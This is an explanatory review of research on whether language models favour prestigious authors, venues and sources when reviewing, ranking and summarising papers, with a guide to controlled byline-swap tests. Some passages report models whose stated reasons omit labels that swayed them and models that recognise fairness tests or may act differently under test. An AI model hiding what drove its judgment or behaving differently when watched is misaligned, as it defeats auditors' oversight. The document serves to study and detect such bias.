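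The study used a machine-learning model to estimate each paper's chance of replicating from its text, rather than repeating all the experiments, so it cannot show that an author's record adds anything to a careful reading. It also covered only papers that journals had accepted. If the journals demanded more of authors from obscure universities, prestige could look irrelevant among published papers even if it predicts quality among submissions. Even so, the results support weighing a person's record more than they support weighing a university's name.

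Heesen calculated how prejudiced an editor could be before hiding names would produce a better journal. When reviews were noisy and the journal accepted only 0.7% of papers under anonymous review, the editor could accept men's papers 2.66 percentage points more often than women's before the harm outweighed the benefit of knowing who wrote each paper. That is an enormous bias at such a selective journal. When reviews were accurate and the journal accepted about 23% of papers, the threshold was 2.23 points, a relatively mild bias.

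### Counting the same credential twice

Even accurate information can mislead if two people adjust for it in turn. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example takes the byline into account and reports that a paper from group A has a 63% chance of being sound. The editor also sees the byline and makes the same adjustment again, which raises the estimate to 75%. The estimate for an equally promising paper from group B stays at 50%, so a justified gap of 13 points grows to 25.

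Goldman proves a more general result about agreement between experts. If expert X believes a claim, the agreement of expert Y strengthens the case only if

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

A disciple who repeats whatever a guru says is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so a thousand disciples add no evidence to the guru's opinion. Likewise, an LLM reviewer that judged a paper only by its byline would give no new information to an editor who could read the byline. Credentials can also overlap. If a university hires people who publish in top journals, and those journals favour people from that university, an author's post and publications are partly the same evidence.

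An editor who knew how much the byline had affected a review could subtract the effect, but the review may not show it. *The Judge Who Never Admits (2026)* tested LLM judges on answers to everyday questions and on creative writing. Whether the judges' explanations mentioned a writer's education varied greatly by model and type of text. The explanations almost never mentioned the writer's age, even when it had changed the judgment.

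A safer approach is to withhold the information from the reviewer. In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker suggest that an author's name, affiliation and track record could be treated as irrelevant to evaluating research. Information can matter to a final decision and still be unhelpful to someone who contributes to that decision. For example, a suspect's confession is evidence of guilt, but a fingerprint examiner should compare the prints without knowing about it, because the court considers the confession separately.

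### Advantages that build up over a career

Merton's Matthew effect is the tendency for recognition to go to people who already have it. *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2019) shows that this can happen without prejudice. It considers two research programmes that produce equally good work, where the editor knows more authors in the established one. As long as knowing an author sometimes changes a decision, the established programme will have a higher acceptance rate, better accepted papers on average, or both. Readers who see only the published papers may conclude that the established programme does better work.

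With the acceptance rates in the simplified version of Heesen's model, 1,000 submissions from known authors would produce about 51 publications, compared with 42 from equally good unknown authors. The next editor then sees those publications as part of each author's track record. Relying on track records therefore gradually makes them worse evidence of ability, because they increasingly reflect earlier credentials.

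Anonymous review does not completely solve the problem. Heesen and Romeijn also consider an editor who judges only by the reviews when programmes differ in average quality. Good papers from the weaker programme are usually more likely to be rejected than good papers from the stronger one, because more of them are only just good enough and noisy reviews are most often wrong near the threshold.

### How to tell when the weight is too large

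To show that a model gives credentials too much weight, researchers would need papers whose soundness someone has since established, for instance by repeating the experiment or checking the proof. The model would score the papers without names, and the researchers would estimate how well the scores and the authors' credentials together predicted which papers were sound:

log odds that a paper is sound = a + b × (blind score) + c × (prestige)

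Prestige is 1 for a prestigious author and 0 otherwise, so c measures what the credential adds to the model's own reading. Dividing c by b gives the prestige effect that the evidence would justify, in points on the model's scoring scale. If b were 0.5 and c were 0.1, a prestigious author would deserve an extra 0.2 points, and the half-point that Claude Opus 5 added for a famous author in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues would be too much. No published study appears to have estimated c for an LLM reviewer.

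Other results would be suspicious even without such data. A large prestige effect on a complete proof would be hard to justify, and so would an effect that stayed the same when the reviewer could check the data and code. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the advantage of famous authors shrank only slightly when models read the full main text instead of the abstract. The models may have given credentials too much weight, or they may have learned little from the rest of the paper.

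## Whether credentials sway search, ranking and summaries

Even if no LLM reviewer scores a paper, it may still reach readers through a tool that searches, ranks or summarises research. Demand for such tools is growing with the literature. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 42,152 papers in October 2026, a record at the time. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and arXiv had just limited each submitter to two papers a month. Nobody can read that much, so models increasingly do literature triage, which means selecting the papers from a large set that deserve reading, inclusion or citation.

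Experiments have tested whether a source label changes which claims a model accepts and which papers it picks. The labels were mostly journals, websites and job titles, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of an author's name or university. No published study appears to have tested whether a model's summary changes when the author is changed and the text stays the same.

### Believing a claim because of its source

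Two studies from 2024 differ on whether references sway language models. Chen and colleagues, in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, found that adding invented references to answers could sway both human and LLM judges. Wan and colleagues, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that a web page's relevance to the question influenced models, while the presence of scientific references had little effect.

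Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) ran a much larger test in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts, half with true claims and half with false ones, drawn from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim comes with a citation giving an author, a journal or other venue, and a year. Half of the citations are real and half are invented. The models also saw every claim without a citation, and another model judged whether each reply contained an error. The table shows how an invented citation changed the error rate.

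| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 points | fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | no clear change |

The errors don't suggest that the models trusted the citations, although Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. A model that trusted citations would accept more of the claims that came with them, so it would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. No model showed that pattern. Llama, GPT and Claude made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, and their increases on true claims were the three largest. They probably treated an unfamiliar citation as a reason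 to doubt the claim, whether or not it was true. The Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds of claim, which could happen if the citation merely distracted them.

Some of that suspicion was reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7.0% with a legal citation and 35.7% with a citation from another field. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. But the researchers had no real citations for the general-knowledge claims and borrowed some from other fields, and these must have looked out of place too. The judging model gave only a yes-or-no verdict, without identifying the type of error, so a reply that accepted a true claim but treated an invented source as real might have counted as an error.

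The presence of a citation affected these models, but the prestige of the journal made little difference. The researchers sorted 480 venues into four tiers of prestige, and error rates differed between tiers by only 0.5 to 3.7 points. Errors did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. The region suggested by the author's surname made no consistent difference either.

The rank of a person who endorses an answer, however, can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. They added a line stating that someone, such as a professor or a high-school student, thought a particular answer was right. Endorsements of wrong answers generally lowered accuracy more when the endorser was more senior. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1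 was right 54.3% of the time without an endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. It rose by 38.1 points when the physician endorsed the correct answer.

The endorsement gave no reasons, so the models were not choosing rank over argument. The researchers also read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, so even the models built to reason step by step could not work through the problem before answering. On the algebra questions, which had five options, the models were right only 18 to 36% of the time on their own. For some of them that is no better than guessing, and it is reasonable to defer to a professor when guessing. The study shows that models recognise professional rank and use it when they have little other information, but a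 model reading a full paper has much more.

Mammen and colleagues also recorded a model's internal activity as it read correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, with no label on either. Subtracting the average difference between the two from the model's activity made the model less easily swayed by wrong answers that experts endorsed. A job title and expert-sounding prose may therefore affect a model partly through the same internal representation.

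When two sources disagree, models tend to side with institutions. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two tables that gave different values for one fact about an invented person, building or event. They measured how much naming the sources changed the answer:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | sources not named)

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses the first table. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. An academic title had only a weak effect.

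Repetition had a much stronger effect. When the prompt contained a social media account's table twice, the models switched from the government agency's answer to the account's, and the average preference shifted by 30 points. When the prompt listed two agreeing accounts above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many sources supported it. A search that returns a press release, three news stories and a blog post about the same study might therefore make the study's findings more persuasive, whoever its authors are.

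Labels that carry no information about expertise can also change a judgment. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political topics. Each model rated every text with no source given and with each of nine source descriptions. Agreement fell in all four models when the text was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner gave one text supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model had judged whether the opinion suited the author, and a model that marked down an ambitious result because it came from a small college would be making a similar mistake.

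### Choosing between papers

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent of a byline swap for literature search. Twelve models handled 2,536 requests for scholarly papers, along with requests for products and hotels. For each request, the model wrote a query, received up to ten results from a search service and chose which to show the user. It saw each result's title, web address and a snippet of text, but could not open the page.

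The researchers first identified which websites each model tended to favour or avoid. They took pairs of results that met the same requirements, one from a favoured site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the sites shown. In the scholarly searches, the models chose the same text 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a favoured site. Since the text and its position were balanced, the site shown must have caused the difference.

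Favoured sites included arXiv, the ACL Anthology (an archive of computational linguistics papers) and PMLR, which publishes machine-learning proceedings. Avoided ones included Medium, Reddit and YouTube. Some of this preference suits users, since someone looking for a paper would rather have the paper than a Reddit thread about it. Choosing a worse match is harder to defend. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one. When the worse match came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model picked the worse match 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. The paired results came from real searches and differed in other ways too, so the site may not explain the whole gap.

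Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference could arise. They trained three small models to choose between products from two invented shops. In one version of the training, the first shop's name was on the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models picked that shop's product 70 to 75% of the time, even when both products met the request equally well. When its name was on the better product only half the time, the models developed no preference. The shop's name had been useful evidence during training, and the models kept using it when it no longer indicated which product was better.

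Missing information seems to make the problem worse. When the researchers added the same price to both products in a pair, the preference for the favoured shop shrank by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested. The models had apparently been inferring the price from the shop's reputation. In a literature search, a model sees only a title and a snippet of each paper, so it has many similar gaps to fill.

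In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) had twelve models choose between papers with equivalent content but different journal or conference names. The models' preferences depended on the topic. They picked the paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. That is more sensible than a fixed ranking by fame, although some prestigious general journals, such as PNAS, did well in every field. The models also preferred venues with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often a venue's recent papers are cited. Instructions may not be enough to remove such preferences, since telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference in a parallel test with news stories.

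These results seem to conflict with AuthorityBench, where journal prestige did not matter. One likely reason is that AuthorityBench presented one claim at a time, while Khan and colleagues made the models choose. AlDahoul and colleagues also found that models showed preferences between countries only when they had to choose, and triage always involves choosing.

None of these experiments changed an author's name or university, and a model that favours PMLR over Medium may not favour Stanford over a small college. No published study appears to have tested whether changing a paper's byline affects how a tool screens it for a literature review.

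Hiding credentials from a ranking tool might not make it neutral. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, cites an earlier analysis of quality scores that a model gave articles based only on their titles and abstracts. Articles tended to score higher if they were in higher-impact journals or had authors from large Western countries. Those articles may have been better, or the model may have been responding to their topic or style.

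Thelwall's results suggest that topic could be part of the explanation. Across 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals, GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work on patients, students and surveys. This pattern could reflect real differences in quality, but Gemma 3 27B favoured different topics, such as machine learning, so at least one of the two models must be biased. If well-funded laboratories do more of the favoured kinds of research, ranking by these scores would help them even if their names were hidden.

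### References and experts recalled from memory

Without a search tool, a chatbot has to suggest papers from memory, and it tends to suggest famous ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports on references suggested by ten models. Among the references that were real, the median number of citations ranged from 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. But human authors also cite famous papers more often than typical ones, so this comparison exaggerates how unusual the models are.

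In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison. They removed 63,944 sentences that cited earlier work from 1,746 computational linguistics conference papers. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, filled each gap with a new sentence and the same number of references. The models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen for the same type of sentence. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because the researchers could count only references they found in a bibliographic database. They found 87% of the human references but only 40 to 82% of the models', and the models may have been more likely to garble or invent the obscure ones.

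The models in this study also cited older work than the human authors did. By contrast, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models favoured recent papers, highly cited papers and prestigious venues. The choice of papers may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues used only papers that came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have known the newest work those papers cited.

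Models that recommend people show the same tendency. When Barolo and colleagues asked six open-weight models to name physics experts (*Whose Name Comes Up?*, 2025), the models favoured senior, productive and highly cited scientists.

This is weak evidence that models give weight to credentials, because a famous paper appears more often in training text and may simply be easier for the model to recall. The effect on a little-known author is the same either way, but if the model is working from memory, hiding names cannot help, while a search tool might.

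Human citation habits are not a neutral standard either. Liu and colleagues found that human authors tended to cite people close to them in their co-author network, especially to support a claim. The models tended to cite people further away in that network.

### Separating the model from the search engine

A search tool replaces the model's memory with a search engine's results, and the engine may favour some papers itself. For any paper,

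P(user sees it) = P(engine returns it) × P(model picks it, if returned)

A model may show famous papers more often only because the search engine returns them more often. Suppose an engine returns a famous paper for 60% of relevant queries and an equally good but obscure one for 30%. A model that picks half of the results without regard to fame will show the famous paper for 30% of queries and the obscure one for 15%. Someone who saw only the final lists might wrongly blame the model. Song and colleagues kept the results fixed and changed only the label, so their test measures only the model's preference.

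The order of search results matters too. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research agents, which search several times and then write a report on what they find. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched fixed collections of medical studies to answer 200 questions. The results listed supporting studies first in some runs and opposing studies first in others. The researchers scored each study's evidence from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported and how strongly. The average score of the studies the agents read differed by about 0.24 between the two orders, or 12% of the scale, although the collections were identical. An engine that ranked papers by citation count could similarly tilt an agent's reading towards the conclusions of well-known authors.

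Measuring this influence and correcting for it are separate tasks. Xiao and colleagues developed a method for estimating what the whole collection shows from the few studies an agent has read. If the method works, it gives the same answer on average whichever studies came first, so it cannot show how much the order affected the agent. Measuring that effect requires changing the order and comparing what the agent reads.

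### Summaries

The best-documented problem with summaries of research is overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the papers, even when prompted for accuracy. For example, "patients in this trial improved" might become "the treatment helps patients". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases.

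In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in summaries by models as in summaries by people. If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, about 55% of the model summaries would have. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better or worse.

Credentials would matter in summaries if models dropped caveats more often for some authors than others. A summary might present a tentative finding as established when it came from a famous laboratory, but keep the caveats when the same finding came from an unknown team. This would be harder to notice than a biased score, because a reader who sees only the summary doesn't know what it left out. Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the authors, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

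The sentences that models wrote for Liu and colleagues are the nearest substitute, since each one briefly describes earlier work. Human authors contrasted their work with the cited paper, or disagreed with it, in 19% of sentences, compared with 11 to 17% for the models. Models replaced critical human sentences with supportive ones in 12.5 to 31.1% of cases, but replaced supportive sentences with critical ones in only 3.6 to 7.6%. The models were free to cite different papers, however, so a more favourable sentence did not necessarily describe the same work more favourably. The results also give little reason to think that the models were protecting famous authors, because their preference for highly cited papers, relative to human authors, was strongest in critical sentences.

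## Controlled tests that separate credentials from content

Published results may not hold for a particular journal's model, papers and instructions, so editors and research groups should test the model they plan to use. The test should vary the byline and the quality of the same papers independently, as Alharbi's did, to measure the effect of each and whether the byline's effect depends on quality.

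### Preparing the papers

The papers should be newer than the model's training data, because a model trained on a paper may have learned who wrote it and how people received it. A journal could use its own recent submissions, with the authors' permission. Public conference archives may hold different versions of accepted and rejected papers. Alharbi found that the public files for accepted ICLR 2026 papers were final versions revised after review, while those for rejected papers were the versions reviewers had read. Comparing a model's scores for the two groups would therefore partly measure the revisions.

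The editor then removes the real authors' names, along with acknowledgements, page headers and anything else that identifies them. Alharbi also deleted the reference lists, since authors tend to cite themselves. But without references, the model cannot properly judge how a paper relates to earlier work. The editor could instead keep the references, ask the model in a separate session who wrote each paper, and drop the papers it recognises.

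Each paper also needs a flawed version. The flaw must be detectable from the file the model receives and serious enough to deserve a lower score. One of Alharbi's examples changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place, which is a real contradiction but too minor to justify rejecting a paper. Another changes a statement that the training and test data do not overlap to "we train and evaluate on the same split", which undermines the whole result. It is best to plant several kinds of flaw, because a model may be good at catching only some of them. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims in Alharbi's test, but neither model in that test caught any of the reversed trends. The original version may also have flaws, so "sound" here means only that it lacks the planted one.

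The editor now gives both versions four bylines: elite, obscure, neutral (a respectable but unremarkable university) and absent. The neutral byline is needed as a baseline alongside the absent one, because some models give higher scores to papers with any author's name. Each type of named byline should include several real institutions, and the same author names should rotate through all of them. The institutions should come from one country. Otherwise the editor has to cross prestige with country, as Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache did, to separate their effects.

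### Running the reviews

Combining two versions of each paper with four bylines makes eight files. The model reviews each file several times, in random order and in a fresh session each time, so that it never sees two versions together. The files should reach the model the same way real submissions will, because Popov found that a label's effect could change with how the label was delivered. Popov's 10,944 short ratings cost about $36, but full reviews of long papers would cost considerably more.

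If the model's step-by-step reasoning can be switched off, the editor should test it both with and without reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then measured how self-interested its answers to other questions were. Without reasoning, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning they showed no sign of the harmful training even when three-quarters of the advice was bad. Kaplan did not study peer review, but reasoning might hide a preference for prestige in a similar way.

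Kaplan also recommends calibrating a test as a laboratory would calibrate a scale. A null test compares two batches of reviews of the same file, and the difference should be close to zero. A known dose is an effect of a given size, added deliberately to check that the test can detect it. In a byline test, the dose could be an instruction to score papers from elite universities half a point higher. If the model follows that instruction and the analysis still finds nothing, the test could not have detected a natural preference of that size either.

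Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used a similar check in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested five models for racial and gender bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. They planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but they measured one of 0.10 as 0.08 with an interval that included zero, so they could easily have missed a real effect that small.

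### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented. Each is an average over many papers and repeated reviews.

| | Elite byline | Obscure byline | Prestige effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound version | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Flawed version | 6.6 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Cost of the flaw | 0.6 | 1.4 | |

Four numbers summarise the result:

- average prestige effect = (0.3 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 0.7
- average content effect = (0.6 + 1.4) ÷ 2 = 1.0
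- ratio of prestige to content = 0.7 ÷ 1.0 = 0.7
- interaction = 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8

The ratio means changing the byline moved the score 70% as much as planting the flaw did. The ratio depends on how serious the planted flaws were, so it is useful for comparing models on the same papers but not as a general measure of bias.

The interaction is the difference between the prestige effect on flawed papers and the effect on sound ones. In this example, prestige reduces the penalty for an error, with the same flaw lowering an obscure author's score by 1.4 points and an elite author's by only 0.6. Credentials should carry the least weight in such cases, because anyone can check the error on the page.

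The interaction matters more than the average because an editor could correct a constant bias. If an elite byline added 0.7 points to every paper, subtracting 0.7 would remove the advantage, and the gap between sound and flawed papers would be the same in both groups. Subtracting 0.7 from the elite scores in the table gives 6.5 for sound papers and 5.9 for flawed ones, which puts sound elite papers below sound obscure ones but leaves flawed elite papers above flawed obscure ones.

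No other constant would solve the problem, because the scores distinguish flawed papers from sound ones less well when the authors are elite. If individual scores follow a normal distribution around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, a random flawed paper would outscore a random sound one about 34% of the time among elite papers and 16% among obscure ones. The average prestige effect can also hide the problem completely. It would be zero for a model that added 0.4 points to famous authors' scores for sound work and subtracted 0.4 for flawed work.

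Score compression can look like shielding. If the model rarely gives more than 7, an elite byline can't raise a sound paper's score much, however strong the model's preference. The editor should therefore also count how many reviews mention the planted flaw. If fewer do so under elite bylines, the model is overlooking errors in those papers. If the count is the same, the model may be noticing the error and forgiving it, or the sound papers' scores may already have been near the top of the range the model uses.

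Scoring the flawed papers with a neutral byline shows whether the gap in their scores comes from the elite byline or the obscure one. A score of about 5.5 would mean that the elite byline raises their scores, while about 6.6 would mean that the obscure byline lowers them.

### How many papers the test needs

With 100 papers, eight versions and five repeats, the test produces 4,000 reviews, but they are not 4,000 independent observations, because reviews of the same paper resemble one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions shared a passage, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. The simplest solution is to average the repeats, calculate one difference between the elite and obscure scores for each paper, and analyse those differences. The number of papers needed is then

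(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² ÷ (effect to detect)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting an effect of 0.3 points takes about 87 papers, and detecting one of 0.1 points takes about 784. Most of the university effects researchers have found are closer to 0.1 than to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, so a test with 50 papers would usually miss them.

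An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference of the same size because it is the difference between two differences. If those two differences each have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently, detecting an interaction of 0.3 takes about 174 papers. Detecting the interaction of 0.8 in the example would take about 25.

More repeats help, but only up to a point. Following Miller, the variance of the differences is

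variance of the true effect between papers + (noise in one elite review + noise in one obscure review) ÷ number of repeats

Suppose the true effect has a variance of 0.5 between papers and each kind of review has a noise variance of 0.25. With one review per version, the total variance is 1, and detecting an effect of 0.3 points takes 87 papers. With five reviews per version, the total variance falls to 0.6 and the requirement to about 52 papers. More reviews can't bring the requirement below 44 papers, because the effect itself varies between papers. The editor should report that variation as well as the average.

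Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to reduce the noise. Doing so may change how the model behaves, and forcing it to give its most likely answer can exaggerate the differences between items. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the smallest variance that a test could achieve. Soft ratings avoid the noise without that problem if the developer provides the probabilities and the model scores without reasoning first.

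In a controlled test, every paper must appear under every byline. Vohra and Ravikiran broke the equivalent rule in a side experiment that tested reworded instructions on a subset of job applications. Applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but those names were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

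### Many comparisons and null results

An editor who compares several bylines, flaws and models should name one main comparison in advance, such as the interaction, and correct the others for multiple testing. Holm's method checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first failure. With three tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last below 0.05. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first would be significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes both methods.

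A non-significant result cannot rule out a small effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to support a claim that any effect is too small to matter. Before running the test, the editor chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as 0.2 points in either direction. One way to choose is to add different amounts to past scores and see how many decisions would have changed. After the test, the editor can rule out effects of that size if the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

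With 100 papers and a standard deviation of 1 point, an estimated effect of 0.05 points has a 90% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.21. The estimate is not significantly different from zero, but the interval does not rule out an effect of 0.2. With 400 papers, the same estimate has an interval from −0.03 to 0.13, which does rule out an effect of 0.2. If the true effect is zero, a study needs about 96 papers to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.3 points, and about 857 to have the same chance of ruling out 0.1.

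Vohra and Ravikiran's study shows why this is necessary. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. However, the confidence interval for the main comparison in the hiring rankings ran from −0.15 to 0.20 places, too wide to exclude the 0.067-place effect that an earlier study had reported in another field. They collected another 12,000 ranked entries, which narrowed the interval to −0.044 to 0.060 and excluded an effect of that size. They could not exclude it in lending or medical triage.

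Even a precise byline test cannot show how much weight credentials deserve. It also provides little evidence about errors subtler than the planted ones, and it can show whether the model is more biased than human reviewers only if people review the same files. As Kaplan points out, a model that behaves differently when questions look like a test can invalidate any measurement of its behaviour.

### Testing tone

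To test tone, the editor gives the model a confident and a cautious version of each paper, both without a byline. It is hard to make sure that only the tone differs. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran this test with papers submitted to ICLR 2026, they automatically scored each rewrite's similarity to the original. The scores were at least 0.99 out of 1, but that is weak evidence that the content stayed the same, because reversing one comparison in a long paper would hardly change the score.

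They also measured factual consistency with AlignScore, which gave 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the cautious ones. Removing the hedges and boosters raised the lower score to 0.935, so hedging explains some of the apparent loss of content. The remaining loss leaves some doubt about whether the cautious versions kept every claim intact.

People should therefore also check the rewrites. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had human raters confirm that the rewritten answers in *Inside the Unfair Judge* had kept their quality. For a research paper, two readers could separately list each version's main claims, with their numbers and the conditions under which they hold. The lists should differ only in how certain the claims sound.

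The model that does the rewriting may also correct grammar or tidy the formatting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that score chatbot answers, proposes rewriting the text twice. The model rewrites a cautious original to be confident, then rewrites that version to be cautious again. The researchers compare only the two rewrites, so any tidying affects both texts. This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the tone. Macharla Vasu and colleagues got similar protection by comparing two rewrites of the same original.

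The editor can test whether tone matters more than credentials by submitting each rewrite under an elite byline and again under an obscure one, keeping the hedging within the range found in real submissions. The test cannot show whether it is a mistake to penalize hedging in ordinary papers.

### Testing literature triage

A triage test keeps the documents fixed and moves the source labels between them. The order of the list needs to change too. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates at the top of a list gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. They balanced order and labels with a Graeco-Latin square. This is a small version for four papers, A to D:

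| List | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, elite | B, obscure | C, neutral | D, no label |
| 2 | B, neutral | A, no label | D, elite | C, obscure |
| 3 | C, no label | D, neutral | A, obscure | B, elite |
| 4 | D, obscure | C, elite | B, no label | A, neutral |

Each paper appears once with each label and once in each position, and each label appears once in each position. If papers with elite labels still get better results on average over many such sets, neither paper quality nor list position can explain the difference.

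For each label, the editor records the paper's average rank, how often the model shortlists it, and how many words it gets in a summary. The editor can also count how many of a paper's stated limitations appear in the summary, which would show whether models omit limitations more often for famous authors. Moving one paper up in the ranking pushes another down, so the unit of analysis should be the whole set of papers.

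The papers in a set should differ in content, because models would rank identical papers equally and the test would reveal nothing about the effect of a label. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. These ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference, because they also ranked applications equally when only the applicant's hobby or neighbourhood differed.

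Because the documents are fixed, the test cannot show which papers a user of a complete search tool would see.

### Why the model's reasons are not enough

A model's answer about whether the byline affected its judgment would be unreliable, though asking would take much less work than running a controlled test. *The Judge Who Never Admits*, from February 2026, tested six models on 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of stories, with a source label on each text. Each model chose the better text and gave a short reason, then did the same with the labels swapped. A judge that ignored the labels would make the same choice both times. GPT-4o never mentioned the labels in its reasons, but it picked the first explanatory answer 18 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source than when the labels were swapped.

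Some models mentioned the labels in their reasons, but not reliably when the labels affected their choices. Qwen3 235B referred to the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for choosing between explanatory answers, although swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Labels describing the authors as educated or uneducated shifted its choices between stories by 74 points, but only 13% of its reasons mentioned them. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models that reason at length might mention influential labels more often.

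Direct questions also have problems, because a model's answer can depend mainly on how the question is worded. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models some of their earlier disguised requests, in which the applications differed in quality and the names differed in race, and asked them to choose each request's purpose from a list. The models chose "fairness test" for 70% of these requests, but also for 74% of similar requests that compared no racial groups. When the models had to describe the purpose of the disguised requests in their own words, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias.

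Researchers who have access to a model's internal activity can also look for bias there. In three open-weight models, Xu and colleagues found patterns of activity associated with biased scores. Adding such a pattern while the model read a neutral answer reproduced the bias, and subtracting it from a biased case restored the original score. The patterns also helped predict which answers would lose points because of a negative cue, with an accuracy measure (AUC) of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only the text reached about 0.63. An editor who uses a commercial model through its website cannot use this method.

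### Detecting bias in the text of reviews

A byline can change what a review criticises, or how harshly, without changing the score. Manzoor and Shah (2020), in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, developed a way to detect this in human reviews. They used 16,880 reviews from ICLR, which switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. They trained a program to guess from the text of a review whether the paper had an author in the United States or Canada. Authors in different countries may work on different topics, so they trained a second program to make the same guess from the paper's abstract. They then calculated

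disparity = success at guessing from reviews ÷ success at guessing from abstracts

If visible names affected the reviews, the disparity should have fallen once the conference hid them. It fell by 0.166 between 2017 and 2018 (95% confidence interval 0.063 to 0.270). Over the same period, the average ratings lead of US and Canadian papers shrank from 0.67 to 0.30 points. Neither measure changed significantly in the following years, when names stayed hidden. The method found no significant gender bias, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

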